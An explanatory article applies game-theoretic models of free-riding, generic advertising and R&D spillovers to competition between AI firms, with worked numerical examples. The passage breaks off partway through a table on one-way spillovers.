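# Free-riding by weaker firms on shared investments in AI development races

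## What AI firms share, and what it means to free-ride

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also give away part of their work, including research, trained models that others can download, and the software they use to test models for dangerous behaviour. Rivals can use all of this without paying for it. Economists call this free-riding, and they usually worry that it discourages the firm that pays from investing. It is less clear whether free-riding helps a weaker firm gain ground on a stronger one, in what sense, and for how long.

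The safety testing of Apertus, a family of language models from a Swiss public research project, is a small example. Outside researchers built most of the testing tools listed in the technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026), including HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. For one test of toxic language, the team also used Meta's Llama Guard 3, a model that reads answers and labels them safe or unsafe. Meta paid to train this model, and the Apertus team downloaded it for free. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares Llama Guard 3 with similar free models from Google and the research institute Allen AI.

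Meta also develops its own language models. On a test of whether a model calls the right software function for a request, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scores 70.1 percent and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, scores 71.6. So Meta's spending helped a developer whose model comes close to one of Meta's own, at least on this test. The scores don't show whether Meta lost any customers as a result.

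A *shared investment* is spending by one firm that its rivals can also benefit from. Llama Guard 3 is an example. Inspect, the free testing framework that the UK government released, does not quite fit, because a government is not a competitor. A *private investment* is spending whose benefits go to the firm that pays, often at its rival's expense, such as a sales team, an exclusive data licence, or a model that the firm keeps on its own servers. When such spending takes a rival's customers, the rival's loss is *business stealing*. A *spillover* is the part of one firm's investment that benefits another firm that did not pay for it.

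*Free-riding* means using a shared investment while contributing nothing to it. *Cheap riding* means contributing something, but less than one's share of the benefit. Both terms apply to one investment at a time, so a firm can free-ride on one and contribute to another. The Apertus team free-rides on Llama Guard 3, but it publishes its own model weights (the trained parameters that others can download and run) and the scores that bilingual volunteers and team members gave to machine translations. Neither term implies blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates the economist's question of which mechanisms produce public goods efficiently when people can free-ride from the moral philosopher's question of when free-riding is wrong. Only the economist's question is relevant here.

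Free-riding usually still takes some money and work. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian public agency that must choose the safest of several language models when no suitable safety benchmark exists in its language and field. The paper offers a free tool, SimpleAudit, but users still have to supply test scenarios that fit their case and pay for repeated runs. In trials with safe models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run result by 8.3 points out of 100, and it took nine runs to reduce the gap to 0.9. The Apertus team economised on testing by running one toxicity test on a random sample of the prompts. A shared tool therefore saves a developer less than the cost of building it, and a developer with few engineers and little computing power may capture less of that saving than a large one.

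### Three channels to a rival

A shared investment can help a rival by increasing demand for everyone's products, lowering the rival's costs, or reducing a risk that all firms bear.

The clearest examples of the demand channel come from older industries. *Investment in the common good* (Kim and Kwon, 2022) gives the example of an electronics retailer that pays for technology training for disadvantaged people and so creates customers for every shop in the industry. It also cites advertising for orange juice and salmon, where one firm's campaign can also increase its competitors' sales. These are analogies for AI, where the closest counterparts are probably public demonstrations, courses that teach people to use AI models, and common technical standards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, donated one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, to the Linux Foundation. The protocol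 connects models to outside data and software, which can make AI products more useful whichever model a buyer picks. One tool economists use to study this channel is the Bass duopoly model, in which two firms spend to win first-time buyers from a common pool.

Published research, open weights and training data mostly work through the cost channel. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists free-riding on the front-runner's research among the advantages of entering a market late, and concedes that such advantages may outweigh those of being first. Apertus is again an example. To teach its larger model which answers people prefer, the team collected answers from 24 models and had a model from the Chinese company Alibaba grade them. A smaller Alibaba model judged further answers later in the same stage. Over that stage, the larger model's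 average score on the team's own set of tests rose from 55.3 to 61.2 percent. Part of the rise came from the team's own work, so 5.9 percentage points is an upper limit on what the borrowed models contributed. A rival can also benefit from the work of a developer that did not want to share it, by using *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

Safety research and safety tests belong largely to the risk channel. If one company's model causes serious harm, customers may distrust all such models and legislators may restrict the whole industry. Askell and her co-authors call this a shared downside and count it among the conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. When a company prevents such an accident, firms that contributed nothing also benefit, even if they never use the test or safety method involved. This separates the risk channel from the cost channel.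 Meta could have kept Llama Guard 3 to itself, but a company that prevents a scandal cannot stop its rivals from benefiting.

Many safety tools help other firms through both channels. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. The model passed 93 percent of HarmBench tests when it had safety instructions, and 98.25 percent when its developers also filtered inputs and outputs with Llama Guard 3, so failures fell by three quarters. The developers gained privately by saving the expense of building a filter. If fewer harmful answers reach the public as a result, every firm in the industry gains a little, including Meta. Petri, Anthropic's free set of tests for deception and similar tendencies, works on any language model and also offers both private and industry-wide gains.

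### Four meanings of a gain

The claim that "the weaker firm gains" can refer to a rise in its *market share*, its *profit flow* (profit at one moment), or its *discounted value* (the sum of all its future profit, with later profit counted for less). Each can be compared with its past level or with what it would have been if nothing had been shared. A firm may do better than last year and still do worse than it would have if its rival had kept everything private.

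Suppose the weaker firm sold 20 of the 100 subscriptions in a market last year, at a profit of 1 each. The stronger firm then shares something. The example covers the next two years and discounts second-year profit by dividing it by 1.1. If the weaker firm's profit had stayed at 20 a year, those two years would have been worth 20 + 20/1.1 = 38.2. The table gives four invented outcomes for the weaker firm.

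| What follows the sharing | Market share, year 1 | Profit, year 1 | Profit, year 2 | Discounted value | Discounted value if nothing had been shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market grows to 150, and the firm sells 25 | 16.7% | 25 | 25 | 47.7 | 38.2 |
| Costs fall, prices fall further, and the firm sells 30 of 100 at a profit of 0.5 each | 30% | 15 | 15 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| The firm sells 25 of 100, then only 10 | 25% | 25 | 10 | 34.1 | 38.2 |
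| The firm sells 25 of 100, but would have sold 30 without the sharing | 25% | 25 | 25 | 47.7 | 57.3 |

In the growing market, the firm loses share but makes more money. In the price war, its share rises by half and its profit falls by a quarter. In the third row, it gains share and profit at first, then loses more than it gained. The last row is the easiest to misread, because share, profit and discounted value are all higher than the old figures would imply. It could describe a company that sells a model while its larger rival starts giving a similar one away. The company still grows, but more slowly than it would have otherwise.

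In Kim and Kwon's model, two firms depend on one stock of a common good, such as the public's goodwill towards a product, which tends to decline unless a firm pays to restore it. Both firms earn the same profit flow at every moment, and that flow rises with the stock. A firm that restores the stock pays a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit it adds. Each firm's discounted value is its expected discounted profit minus its own payments, so a firm that lets the other pay has a higher discounted value even though their profit flows are identical.

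### Two firms and one common good

A simpler example leaves time out altogether. Two firms can each add to a library of safety tests that lowers a risk to both. The stronger firm contributes *x* and the weaker firm *y*, and the size of the library is *x* + *y*. Each unit is worth 2 to the stronger firm, which has more customers to lose in a scandal, and 1 to the weaker. (Models of free-riding measure strength in different ways, by the effectiveness of a firm's spending, by its profit margin or by its current position; here it is the value of the good to the firm.) Contributions have quadratic costs: the first tests are cheap, but each further one takes scarcer staff. The net gains are:

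- stronger firm: 2(*x* + *y*) − *x*²/2
- weaker firm: (*x* + *y*) − *y*²/2

One more unit costs the stronger firm *x* and brings it a benefit of 2, so it stops at *x* = 2. By the same reasoning, the weaker firm stops at *y* = 1. These choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Each firm ignores what its contribution is worth to the other. A unit contributed by either firm is worth 3 to the two combined, so their joint gain is highest when *x* = 3 and *y* = 3.

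| | Each firm chooses alone | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger firm's contribution | 2 | 3 |
| Weaker firm's contribution | 1 | 3 |
| Size of the library | 3 | 6 |
| Stronger firm's net gain | 4 | 7.5 |
| Weaker firm's net gain | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Joint net gain | 6.5 | 9 |

Left to themselves, the firms build a library half the size that would serve them best. The weaker firm is a cheap rider because it receives a third of the benefit (3 of 9) but bears only a fifth of the cost (0.5 of 2.5). It still makes some tests, since the first ones cost so little that making none would lower its net gain from 2.5 to 2.

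The joint optimum makes the weaker firm worse off. The firm would have to triple its contribution, raising its cost from 0.5 to 4.5, while the library's value to it would rise by only 3, so an appeal to the common interest gives it no reason to agree. However, the stronger firm gains 3.5 from the move to the joint optimum, and could leave both firms better off by paying the weaker firm any amount between 1 and 3.5 to agree.

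### Olson's claim

The economist Mancur Olson gave the general form of this argument in 1965. He claimed that in small groups with a common interest, the smaller members tend to exploit the larger ones. The member who values a common good most keeps paying for it until one more unit costs more than it is worth to them. By then the smaller members have more of the good than they would have bought for themselves, so they buy none. By "exploit" Olson meant only a mismatch between what members pay and what they receive, and he apologised for the word's moral overtones.

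Olson's version is harsher than the library example because he assumed a different kind of cost. In the library example, each firm's own first units are cheap, whereas in Olson's account the cost of the next unit depends on how much of the good the group already has, whoever pays for it. Suppose the cost of the next test equals the library's current size. The stronger firm builds up to 2, where one more test would cost exactly what it is worth to that firm. The weaker firm would have stopped at 1, so it pays nothing and becomes a true free-rider. Both firms end with a net gain of 2.

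The claim also assumes that members decide independently and that nobody can shut a non-payer out. Olson considered bargaining but thought it would seldom change the result, because a large member that carried out a threat to cut its contribution would mainly hurt itself. He also set aside the effect of paying on a member's wealth. Including it would moderate the result, because a member that has spent heavily becomes less willing to spend more, and one that has received the good for free can better afford to add to it.

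For AI firms, the most doubtful assumption is that one member's success doesn't harm the others. Olson himself recognized this limit, noting that a firm that prospers in a market becomes a more formidable rival. In the library example with separate costs, suppose that each new test also moves business worth 1 from the stronger firm to the weaker, perhaps because buyers now trust a lesser-known supplier. A test is then worth 1 to the stronger firm and 2 to the weaker, and the firms' contributions are reversed. The weaker firm pays four fifths of the cost and has a net gain of 4, while the stronger firm has a net gain of 2.5.

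## A duopoly in which both firms can pay to enlarge the market

*Generic advertising* promotes a product in general, such as milk. It is a shared investment because it brings new customers into the market and every dairy sells more. *Brand advertising* for one dairy's milk is a private investment that pays off largely by taking customers from other dairies (business stealing). In *Generic and Brand Advertising Strategies in a Dynamic Duopoly*, Bass, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2005) studied how two competing firms divide their spending between generic and brand advertising, and what happens when one firm is stronger.

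Bass and his co-authors built a *differential game*, a continuous-time game in which the players' choices affect how quantities such as sales change. In equilibrium, the firms spend less on generic advertising than would be best for the industry, and this shortfall grows as the firms become more alike. When the weaker firm free-rides, they report, "its instantaneous profit and market share can actually be higher". In the long run, though, market shares depend on how well each firm's brand advertising works, and generic advertising has little effect on them. These results are about advertising, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

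### The rules of the game

Call the two firms' sales S₁ and S₂. Each firm chooses a level of brand effort, u, and a level of generic effort, a. Huang, Leng and Liang (2012), in *Recent Developments in Dynamic Advertising Research*, give the equation for firm 1's sales:

dS₁/dt = ρ₁u₁√S₂ − ρ₂u₂√S₁ + θ₁(k₁a₁ + k₂a₂)

The first term is the number of customers firm 1 takes from firm 2. It rises with firm 1's brand effort, the effectiveness of that effort (ρ₁), and the number of customers firm 2 has. The second term is the number firm 2 takes from firm 1. The last term is firm 1's share of the new customers that generic advertising brings in. Both firms' generic efforts add to this inflow, with effectiveness k₁ and k₂, and firm 1 receives a fixed fraction θ₁ of it regardless of who paid. Firm 2's equation is the same with the indices swapped, and θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.

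Huang and colleagues do not give the cost function. The usual choice in this family of models is quadratic, as in the earlier example of the library of safety tests. Firm 1's profit flow is then

mS₁ − (c/2)(u₁² + a₁²)

where m is the profit margin on a unit of sales and c sets the level of costs. This part is a reconstruction. It also treats the margin as given, whereas Bass and his co-authors derive margins from price competition between the firms. The numbers that follow are therefore not theirs, although the reconstruction reproduces the main results they report.

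### Solving the game

The equilibrium is a *closed-loop* one: each firm follows a rule that responds to current sales, instead of a schedule fixed at the start. To find the rules, one asks what each firm is worth at any given level of sales when both firms play as well as they can. Economists call the answer a *value function*. A simple guess is that it is linear in sales:

V₁ = α₁ + β₁S₁ + γ₁S₂

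Here β₁ is the value to firm 1 of having one more customer, and γ₁ is the value to firm 1 of firm 2 having one more customer. Firm 2's customers have value to firm 1 because it may win them later.

If r is the discount rate, the value function has to satisfy

rV₁ = the highest attainable sum of (profit flow + β₁ dS₁/dt + γ₁ dS₂/dt)

An owner who could earn a return of r elsewhere must get the same return from the firm, partly as profit now and partly as growth in the firm's value. Firm 1 chooses u₁ and a₁ to make the sum as large as possible. Setting the marginal cost of each effort equal to its marginal benefit gives

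- brand effort: u₁ = ρ₁δ₁√S₂/c, where δ₁ = β₁ − γ₁
- generic effort: a₁ = k₁g₁/c, where g₁ = θ₁β₁ + θ₂γ₁

A customer is worth β₁ to firm 1 if it buys from firm 1 and γ₁ if it buys from firm 2, so firm 1 gains δ₁ by taking a customer from its rival. A new customer joins firm 1 with probability θ₁ and firm 2 with probability θ₂, and so is worth g₁ to firm 1 on average.

Generic effort is constant because its formula doesn't include sales. A new customer is worth the same to firm 1 whether the market is large or small. Brand effort grows with the market because a bigger rival has more customers to lose. Generic advertising is therefore a larger share of total spending early on than later, as Bass and his co-authors also found.

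The next step is to put both firms' efforts back into the equation for V₁. The square roots now disappear, because firm 1's brand effort contains √S₂ and the sales equation multiplies it by √S₂ again. Everything left is either a constant or proportional to S₁ or S₂, so the linear guess works if the coefficients on the two sides match:

- rβ₁ = m − ρ₂²δ₁δ₂/c
- rγ₁ = ρ₁²δ₁²/(2c)
- rα₁ = (k₁²g₁²/2 + k₂²g₁g₂)/c

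A firm's own customer is worth the margin m minus the expected loss from the rival's attempts to take that customer. A rival's customer is worth firm 1's expected gain from attacking, minus the attack's cost. Generic advertising appears only in the constant α₁, which is the value of future market growth.

Subtracting the second line from the first, and doing the same for firm 2, leaves two equations in δ₁ and δ₂:

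- rδ₁ = m − ρ₂²δ₁δ₂/c − ρ₁²δ₁²/(2c)
- rδ₂ = m − ρ₁²δ₁δ₂/c − ρ₂²δ₂²/(2c)

Neither k nor θ appears in them, so how hard the firms compete for existing customers doesn't depend on how well generic advertising works or who gets the new customers.

This also determines the long-run market shares. Brand advertising moves ρ₁²δ₁S₂/c customers a year towards firm 1 and ρ₂²δ₂S₁/c towards firm 2. Both flows grow with the market, but generic advertising adds the same number of customers every year, so it becomes a smaller part of the total. The shares therefore approach the ratio at which the two brand flows are equal, S₁/S₂ = ρ₁²δ₁/(ρ₂²δ₂). Margins, costs and the discount rate also affect this ratio through δ₁ and δ₂. If these are the same for both firms, only a difference in brand effectiveness can give them different long-run shares.

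### An example with numbers

Let m = c = 1, r = 0.1, ρ₁² = 0.135 and ρ₂² = 0.1. Generic advertising is equally effective for both firms (k = 0.2), and new customers split evenly (θ = 1/2). Firm 1 is stronger in that its brand advertising is about 16 percent more effective. It starts with sales of 0.6, and the weaker firm starts with 0.4. If the discount rate is annual, a unit of time is a year.

The two equations for δ have an exact solution, δ₁ = 20/9 and δ₂ = 2. Everything else follows from it.

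| | Stronger firm | Weaker firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one more customer of its own (β) | 5.56 | 4.00 |
| Value of one more customer of its rival (γ) | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Value of one new customer in the market (g) | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Generic effort (a) | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Profit flow at the start | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Discounted value at the start | 13.95 | 9.93 |

At the start, the stronger firm earns a margin of 0.60 and spends 0.13 on brand advertising and 0.40 on generic advertising, which enlarges the market. The weaker firm earns 0.40 and spends 0.12 and 0.18 respectively. It has two thirds of its rival's sales but a higher profit, because it spends less than half as much on generic advertising.

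Together the firms add about 0.30 to total sales each year. The starting shares of 60 and 40 percent are also the ones at which the brand flows balance (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 0.6), so any movement in the shares comes from generic advertising. After t years the weaker firm's share is

0.4 + 0.0596(1 − e^(−t/2))/(1 + 0.298t)

| Year | Weaker firm's share | Weaker firm's profit flow | Stronger firm's profit flow |
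|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 41.8% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 42.4% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 41.5% | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 40.6% | 2.67 | 4.16 |

The weaker firm's lead in profit lasts about 2.4 years. Its share peaks at about 2.8 years and then drifts back towards 40 percent, taking several decades to lose nearly all of the gain.

### Higher than what?

Bass and his co-authors state that the weaker firm's profit and share "can actually be higher", but in their summary of the results they do not say higher than what, and the equations allow several comparisons.

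The weaker firm's *profit flow* can be higher than its rival's at the same moment, as in the first years of the example, if generic advertising is effective enough. With the other numbers unchanged, k has to exceed about 0.186 for the weaker firm to start ahead. The example's k is only slightly above that, so a modest reduction reverses the result. At k = 0.15, both firms spend less on generic advertising, and the stronger firm starts with a profit flow of 0.24 against the weaker firm's 0.18.

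Higher profit in the first year does not make the weaker firm the better one to own. The stronger firm earns little at first because it invests heavily in customers who will pay later, and it does so because a new customer is worth more to it than to the weaker firm.

In the example, the weaker firm's *market share* rises above 40 percent, which is both its starting level and the share it would have had without generic advertising, but it never gets near the stronger firm's share. The weaker firm could overtake the stronger one in a young market where most newcomers choose it. If starting sales were only 0.06 for the stronger firm and 0.04 for the weaker, and 70 percent of new customers went to the weaker firm, its share would peak at about 58 percent after roughly a year, before brand advertising pulled it back towards 40 percent.

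The weaker firm's share rises because it gets half of the new customers while holding only 40 percent of the old ones. If it got 40 percent of the new ones, its share would not change. Free-riding does not cause the increase. If the weaker firm matched the stronger firm's generic effort, there would be more new customers to split and its share would peak slightly higher, at 42.7 percent, but the extra spending would leave it with an initial loss of 0.12 instead of a profit of 0.10.

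This table compares *discounted value* according to which firms pay to enlarge the market. Brand strategies are the same in every row because they do not depend on generic spending.

| Who pays for generic advertising | Stronger firm's value | Weaker firm's value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.67 | 2.80 |
| Only the weaker firm | 10.00 | 4.60 |
| Only the stronger firm | 8.62 | 8.13 |
| Both, each choosing alone | 13.95 | 9.93 |
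| Both, at the levels that maximise their joint value | 20.05 | 9.58 |

The weaker firm is worth less than its rival throughout, but more than twice what it would be worth if the rival spent nothing on generic advertising (9.93 against 4.60).

The stronger firm benefits just as much from the weaker firm's spending, since each firm's generic advertising adds 5.33 to the other's value. These amounts are equal because, with equal k, the spillover in either direction is k²g₁g₂/(cr). The stronger firm's generic advertising costs it 3.95 in discounted terms, and the weaker firm's costs 1.80. The weaker firm bears 31 percent of the cost and receives 40 percent of the benefit, which makes it a cheap rider. It never free-rides completely, again because of the quadratic costs.

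Moving to the joint optimum in the last row would raise the firms' combined value by about a quarter. But as with the library, the weaker firm would lose from the move, here by 0.35, unless its rival compensated it.

### Why firms that are alike underspend the most

Each firm ignores the benefit its generic advertising brings to the other. How much this matters depends on how the two firms split the total benefit. If nearly all of it goes to one firm, that firm takes nearly all of it into account, and little of the potential benefit is lost. If the firms are identical, each ignores half of the total benefit from its own generic advertising.

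In the reconstruction with equal k, the firms' combined spending as a fraction of the joint optimum is (g₁² + g₂²)/(2(g₁ + g₂)²). This is 25 percent for identical firms and 26 percent in the example, where the firms differ only moderately. It approaches 50 percent as one firm's benefit shrinks to zero. The remaining shortfall exists only because the joint optimum also uses that firm's first units of effort, which are cheap. If that firm's generic advertising is also ineffective, the shortfall disappears. The problem grows quickly with more firms. Four identical firms that each decide alone would make a quarter of the jointly optimal effort and spend a sixteenth of the money.

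A market dominated by one firm may therefore get more shared investment than a market of equals, and the weaker firm's cheap riding is also most visible there. Heavy reliance on one firm's spending looks unfair, but it is also a sign that the firm has a reason to invest.

A firm's strength can come from sources other than brand advertising. In *Advertising coopetition* (2001), an earlier model of the same choice, who pays depends on the firms' profit margins, their starting market shares and how strongly demand responds to their advertising. It also depends on whether brand advertising itself enlarges the market, which the equations above leave out.

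If the two firms decided on generic advertising jointly, they would still compete for each other's customers through brand advertising. *Brand and Generic Advertising Strategies in a Dynamic Monopoly with Two Brands* (Koroleva and Zenkevich, 2009) extends the model to a single company that owns both brands, so it cannot leave generic advertising to a rival. With the example's numbers, this company would do no brand advertising, because it earns nothing by moving a customer from one of its brands to the other. Each new customer would be worth 10 to it, the margin of 1 a year divided by the discount rate. The same customer is worth only 7.4 to the two competing firms together, because they will spend part of the margin competing for customers. The single owner would spend 4 a year on generic advertising, while the competing firms spend 0.58. Much of this gap comes from the competition for customers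 and would remain even if neither firm free-rode.

### A deadline and a full market

Constant generic spending depends on two assumptions, that the game never ends and that the supply of new customers never runs out.

In *Advertising Competition with Market Expansion for Finite Horizon Firms*, Bass, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2005) study a game that ends on a fixed date, solving it explicitly for identical firms and numerically for unequal ones. In the equations above, if sales have no value after that date, a new customer who arrives shortly before it has little time to repay the cost of advertising. With a margin of 1 and an even split, a new customer who arrives one year before the end is worth at most 0.5 to each of two identical firms, compared with 3.7 if the game never ended and both had the weaker firm's brand effectiveness. Generic effort falls in proportion to this value and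 reaches zero at the deadline. A firm that expects to run out of money or be sold is in a similar position, unless the buyer pays for the customers it has won.

Huang and colleagues describe a version of the model in which the market has a ceiling, M. The effect of generic advertising is multiplied by √(M − S₁ − S₂), so it weakens as fewer people remain to be won. Bass and his co-authors found that generic advertising then declines over time. In the reconstruction, each firm's generic effort falls to zero as the market fills, and the long-run shares are the same as before. The ceiling lowers the value to a firm of its own customers and of its rival's customers by the same amount, so the gain from taking a customer does not change.

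### One budget for both jobs

Often the same campaign promotes both the product in general and the firm's own brand, so a firm can't cut its generic advertising without weakening its brand, as it could in the models so far. In *On pure-strategy Nash equilibria in a duopolistic market share model* (Binner, Ciardiello and colleagues, 2019), each firm sets a single advertising budget and never changes it. The spending brings new buyers into the market and also takes customers from the rival, with diminishing returns in both uses. The market has a maximum size, and new buyers are split equally between the two firms, whoever paid for the advertising.

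Binner and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium in which both firms spend something if margins are high enough and the discount rate is close to zero. In their numerical example, one firm is better at both kinds of advertising. The weaker firm's share first rises as the market grows and later falls as its rival steals business, much as in the 2005 model. But the weaker firm is not a cheap rider, and Binner and colleagues think this is because the budget is combined.

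Their payoff formula confirms this and shows what the result depends on. As the discount rate approaches zero, a firm's average yearly profit approaches its margin times its long-run market share, minus its budget. Generic advertising drops out because a very patient firm hardly cares how soon the market fills up, so the firms compete only over shares. Two firms with equal margins and the same diminishing returns then choose the same budget, even if one firm's brand advertising is twice as effective as the other's. In that case the weaker firm pays half of the total and gets a third of the market.

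The weaker firm spends to defend its share, and the market grows as a by-product, so this result does not show that weaker firms willingly support a common good. If the firms were less patient, the speed at which the market grows would matter again, and so would the temptation to let the other firm pay for that growth.

The condition on margins is also much harder for a weak firm to meet. Suppose one unit of spending produces half of the maximum effect in both uses, and brand effectiveness is 0.8 for one firm and 0.2 for the other. The stronger firm then needs a margin above 0.875, and the weaker firm needs one above 6.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a weaker firm that misses it might still contribute, although the proof does not cover that case.

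### Defending customers, and fearing a larger rival

Firms also spend money on keeping their existing customers, for example through loyalty discounts or long contracts. In the reconstruction, lowering ρ² makes customers harder to take, which approximates successful defence. When ρ² falls from 0.1 to 0.01 for two identical firms, each firm's generic effort rises from 0.74 to 0.85. Firms have more reason to enlarge a market when they expect to spend less on fighting over it, but the calculation leaves out the cost of the defence itself.

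A more serious complication is that γ, the value a firm places on its rival's customers, could be negative if larger sales made the rival more dangerous, say by paying for a bigger sales force. In the 2005 model γ is always positive, because a larger rival has more customers to lose and its size does not make it any better at attacking. If new customers split evenly between the firms, a firm stops paying for generic advertising and spends only on attack and defence once the harm from one more customer for its rival equals the gain from one more of its own.

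The harm done by a stronger rival builds up over time, so a firm might refuse to enlarge the market early in the contest and start only near the end. This is the opposite of the basic finite-horizon case, in which generic spending declines as the deadline approaches.

### What must hold for AI

A shared investment in AI works like generic advertising only if it brings in customers who would otherwise have bought from nobody. Courses, public demonstrations and common standards such as the Model Context Protocol plausibly do this. Open weights fit less well because some people who download a free model would otherwise have paid for one, so the release takes customers from rivals, and perhaps from the company that released it, as well as creating new ones.

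The investment must also leave the firms' competitive strength unchanged, which is the condition AI is most likely to break. In the example, no amount of generic advertising moves the weaker firm's long-run share away from 40 percent. But if the stronger firm shared something that made the weaker firm as effective as itself (raising ρ₂² from 0.1 to 0.135), the weaker firm's long-run share would be 50 percent. Published research and open weights can strengthen a rival in this way because it can build them into its own product. They work through the cost channel, where a temporary gain in share can become permanent, and they need separate economic models.

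The 2005 model lets a firm add generic advertising without giving up any brand advertising, so it fits AI companies only if shared work doesn't take money and staff from their competitive effort. A company with a fixed number of researchers and chips may have to choose between the two. If its researchers build safety tests for everyone instead of improving its own product, its rival gains from both the tests and the weaker competition. But some shared work also wins customers for the company that pays for it, for instance by giving it a reputation for careful testing. In that case, the single budget of Binner and colleagues is the closer analogy, and the weaker firm has a reason to contribute too.

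A rival's growth must not be too threatening either. AI companies put revenue into computing power and training, so a customer who goes to a competitor today may help pay for a better competing model next year. A company that expects this may place a negative value on its rival's customers, which would make it reluctant to enlarge the market for both.

The weaker firm gains market share only if its share of the benefit exceeds its existing share of sales. That is plausible for a standard that makes it easier to try a lesser-known supplier, but less plausible for safety work that prevents a scandal. If a scandal would drive away the same fraction of every AI firm's customers, preventing it would leave market shares unchanged, though the weaker firm would still keep customers and profit that it had done nothing to protect.

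## Models in which one firm's research lowers its rival's costs

Unlike generic advertising, shared research can lower a rival's costs and so make it a stronger competitor. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) described this effect with a short model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, and economists have extended the model many times since. Neither the original nor the extensions below were written about AI, so they apply to it only by analogy.

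### The threshold at one half

Two identical firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. The price is a − b(q₁ + q₂), so it falls as total output rises. Firm 1's cost per unit is

A − x₁ − βx₂

Here A is the cost before any research, and x₁ and x₂ are the reductions each firm achieves for itself through its own research. The spillover, β, is the fraction of each reduction, between 0 and 1, that the other firm receives without paying. A firm spends γx²/2 on research to lower its own cost by x.

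The way to solve the game is to start with production. Given the research, firm 1's equilibrium output is

q₁ = [a − A + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂]/(3b)

and its profit is bq₁² − γx₁²/2. The sign of (2β − 1) decides whether firm 1 gains or loses sales from its rival's research. That research lowers firm 1's cost by β, and a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's. But it also lowers firm 2's cost by 1, which lets firm 2 take customers. Below β = 1/2, business stealing outweighs the spillover. Above 1/2, the spillover is the larger effect.

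If each firm chooses its research alone, both choose

x* = (a − A)(2 − β)/(4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If they choose their research jointly but still compete in production, both choose

x̂ = (a − A)(1 + β)/(4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

Cooperation here means only that the firms agree on how much research each will do, and β stays the same. A firm acting alone considers the effect of its research on its own output, and this effect is proportional to 2 − β. Partners also count the effect on the other firm's output, which is proportional to 2β − 1, so the total is proportional to 1 + β. This total is larger than 2 − β when β is above 1/2 and smaller when β is below 1/2, so cooperation increases research in the first case and reduces it in the second.

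For an example, let a = 200, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| | β = 0.2, competing | β = 0.2, cooperating | β = 0.8, competing | β = 0.8, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research per firm | 26.3 | 15.9 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| Unit cost after research | 68.4 | 81.0 | 68.4 | 43.8 |
| Output per firm | 43.9 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Profit per firm | 1,231 | 1,323 | 1,616 | 1,736 |

At β = 0.2, the competing firms do more research than is best for them jointly, because each is partly trying to take the other's customers. At β = 0.8, they do too little, which is the free-rider problem. They are still better off than at β = 0.2, because each gets more from the other's work and they reach the same unit cost with a third less research. With these numbers, research per firm falls steadily as β rises, but the total cost reduction is greatest at β = 1/2.

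### When one firm is stronger

Models with identical firms cannot show whether sharing research helps a weaker firm. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) models two firms, one of which has a lower initial production cost, cheaper research or both. In the simulations, this stronger firm does more research and sells more than its rival, whether or not the two cooperate on research.

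The effect of the spillover on the weaker firm follows from the model's equations. In one of the paper's cases, the firms start with equal production costs, but research is five times as expensive for the weaker firm. Raising the spillover, β, from 0 to 1 increases the weaker firm's share of sales only from 49.6 to 50 percent, because research hardly affects costs at these values. Its profit rises from 1,268 to 1,288. The stronger firm halves its research, and its profit falls from 1,292 to 1,285, slightly below the weaker firm's.

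The pattern is easier to see where research matters more. In a variant of the earlier example, the weaker firm's initial unit cost is 110 instead of 100. Both firms have the same research costs and compete at both stages.

| Spillover, in both directions | Stronger firm's research | Weaker firm's research | Weaker firm's share | Stronger firm's profit | Weaker firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
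| β = 0 | 37.1 | 17.1 | 31.6% | 1,724 | 367 |
| β = 0.2 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 38.5% | 1,683 | 657 |
| β = 0.5 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 42.1% | 1,793 | 948 |
| β = 1 | 15.2 | 11.9 | 43.9% | 1,858 | 1,134 |

The weaker firm gains both share and profit as the spillover β rises, and the stronger firm cuts its research by more than half. But if neither firm could do research, the weaker firm would have 42.1 percent of sales and a profit of 711. Research therefore hurts the weaker firm badly when results are kept secret, and much of the share it gains as β rises only makes up for that loss. The stronger firm loses a little from a small spillover but gains from a large one, because it also receives its rival's results and spends less on research.

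Unequal firms may still disagree about whether to set their research jointly. Lukatch and Plasmans conclude that a firm whose only large advantage is cheap research prefers to compete, while its weaker partner wants to cooperate. If the advantage is in production, the preferences reverse. They state the opposite in both cases when discussing their simulations, but solving the model at their values, with β at 0 and at 1, supports their conclusions. They do not consider side payments, which could settle the disagreement.

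### When only the weaker firm can copy

So far the stronger firm has received something in return. Suppose instead that the weaker firm's results never reach the stronger firm, but the rest of the example is unchanged.

| Spillover, to the weaker firm only | Stronger firm's research | Weaker firm's research | Weaker firm's share | Stronger firm's profit | Weaker firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
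| β = 0 | 37.1 | 17.1 | 31.6% | 1,724 | 367 |
| β = 0.2 | 26.4 | 25.7 | 46.7% | 1,234 | 824 |
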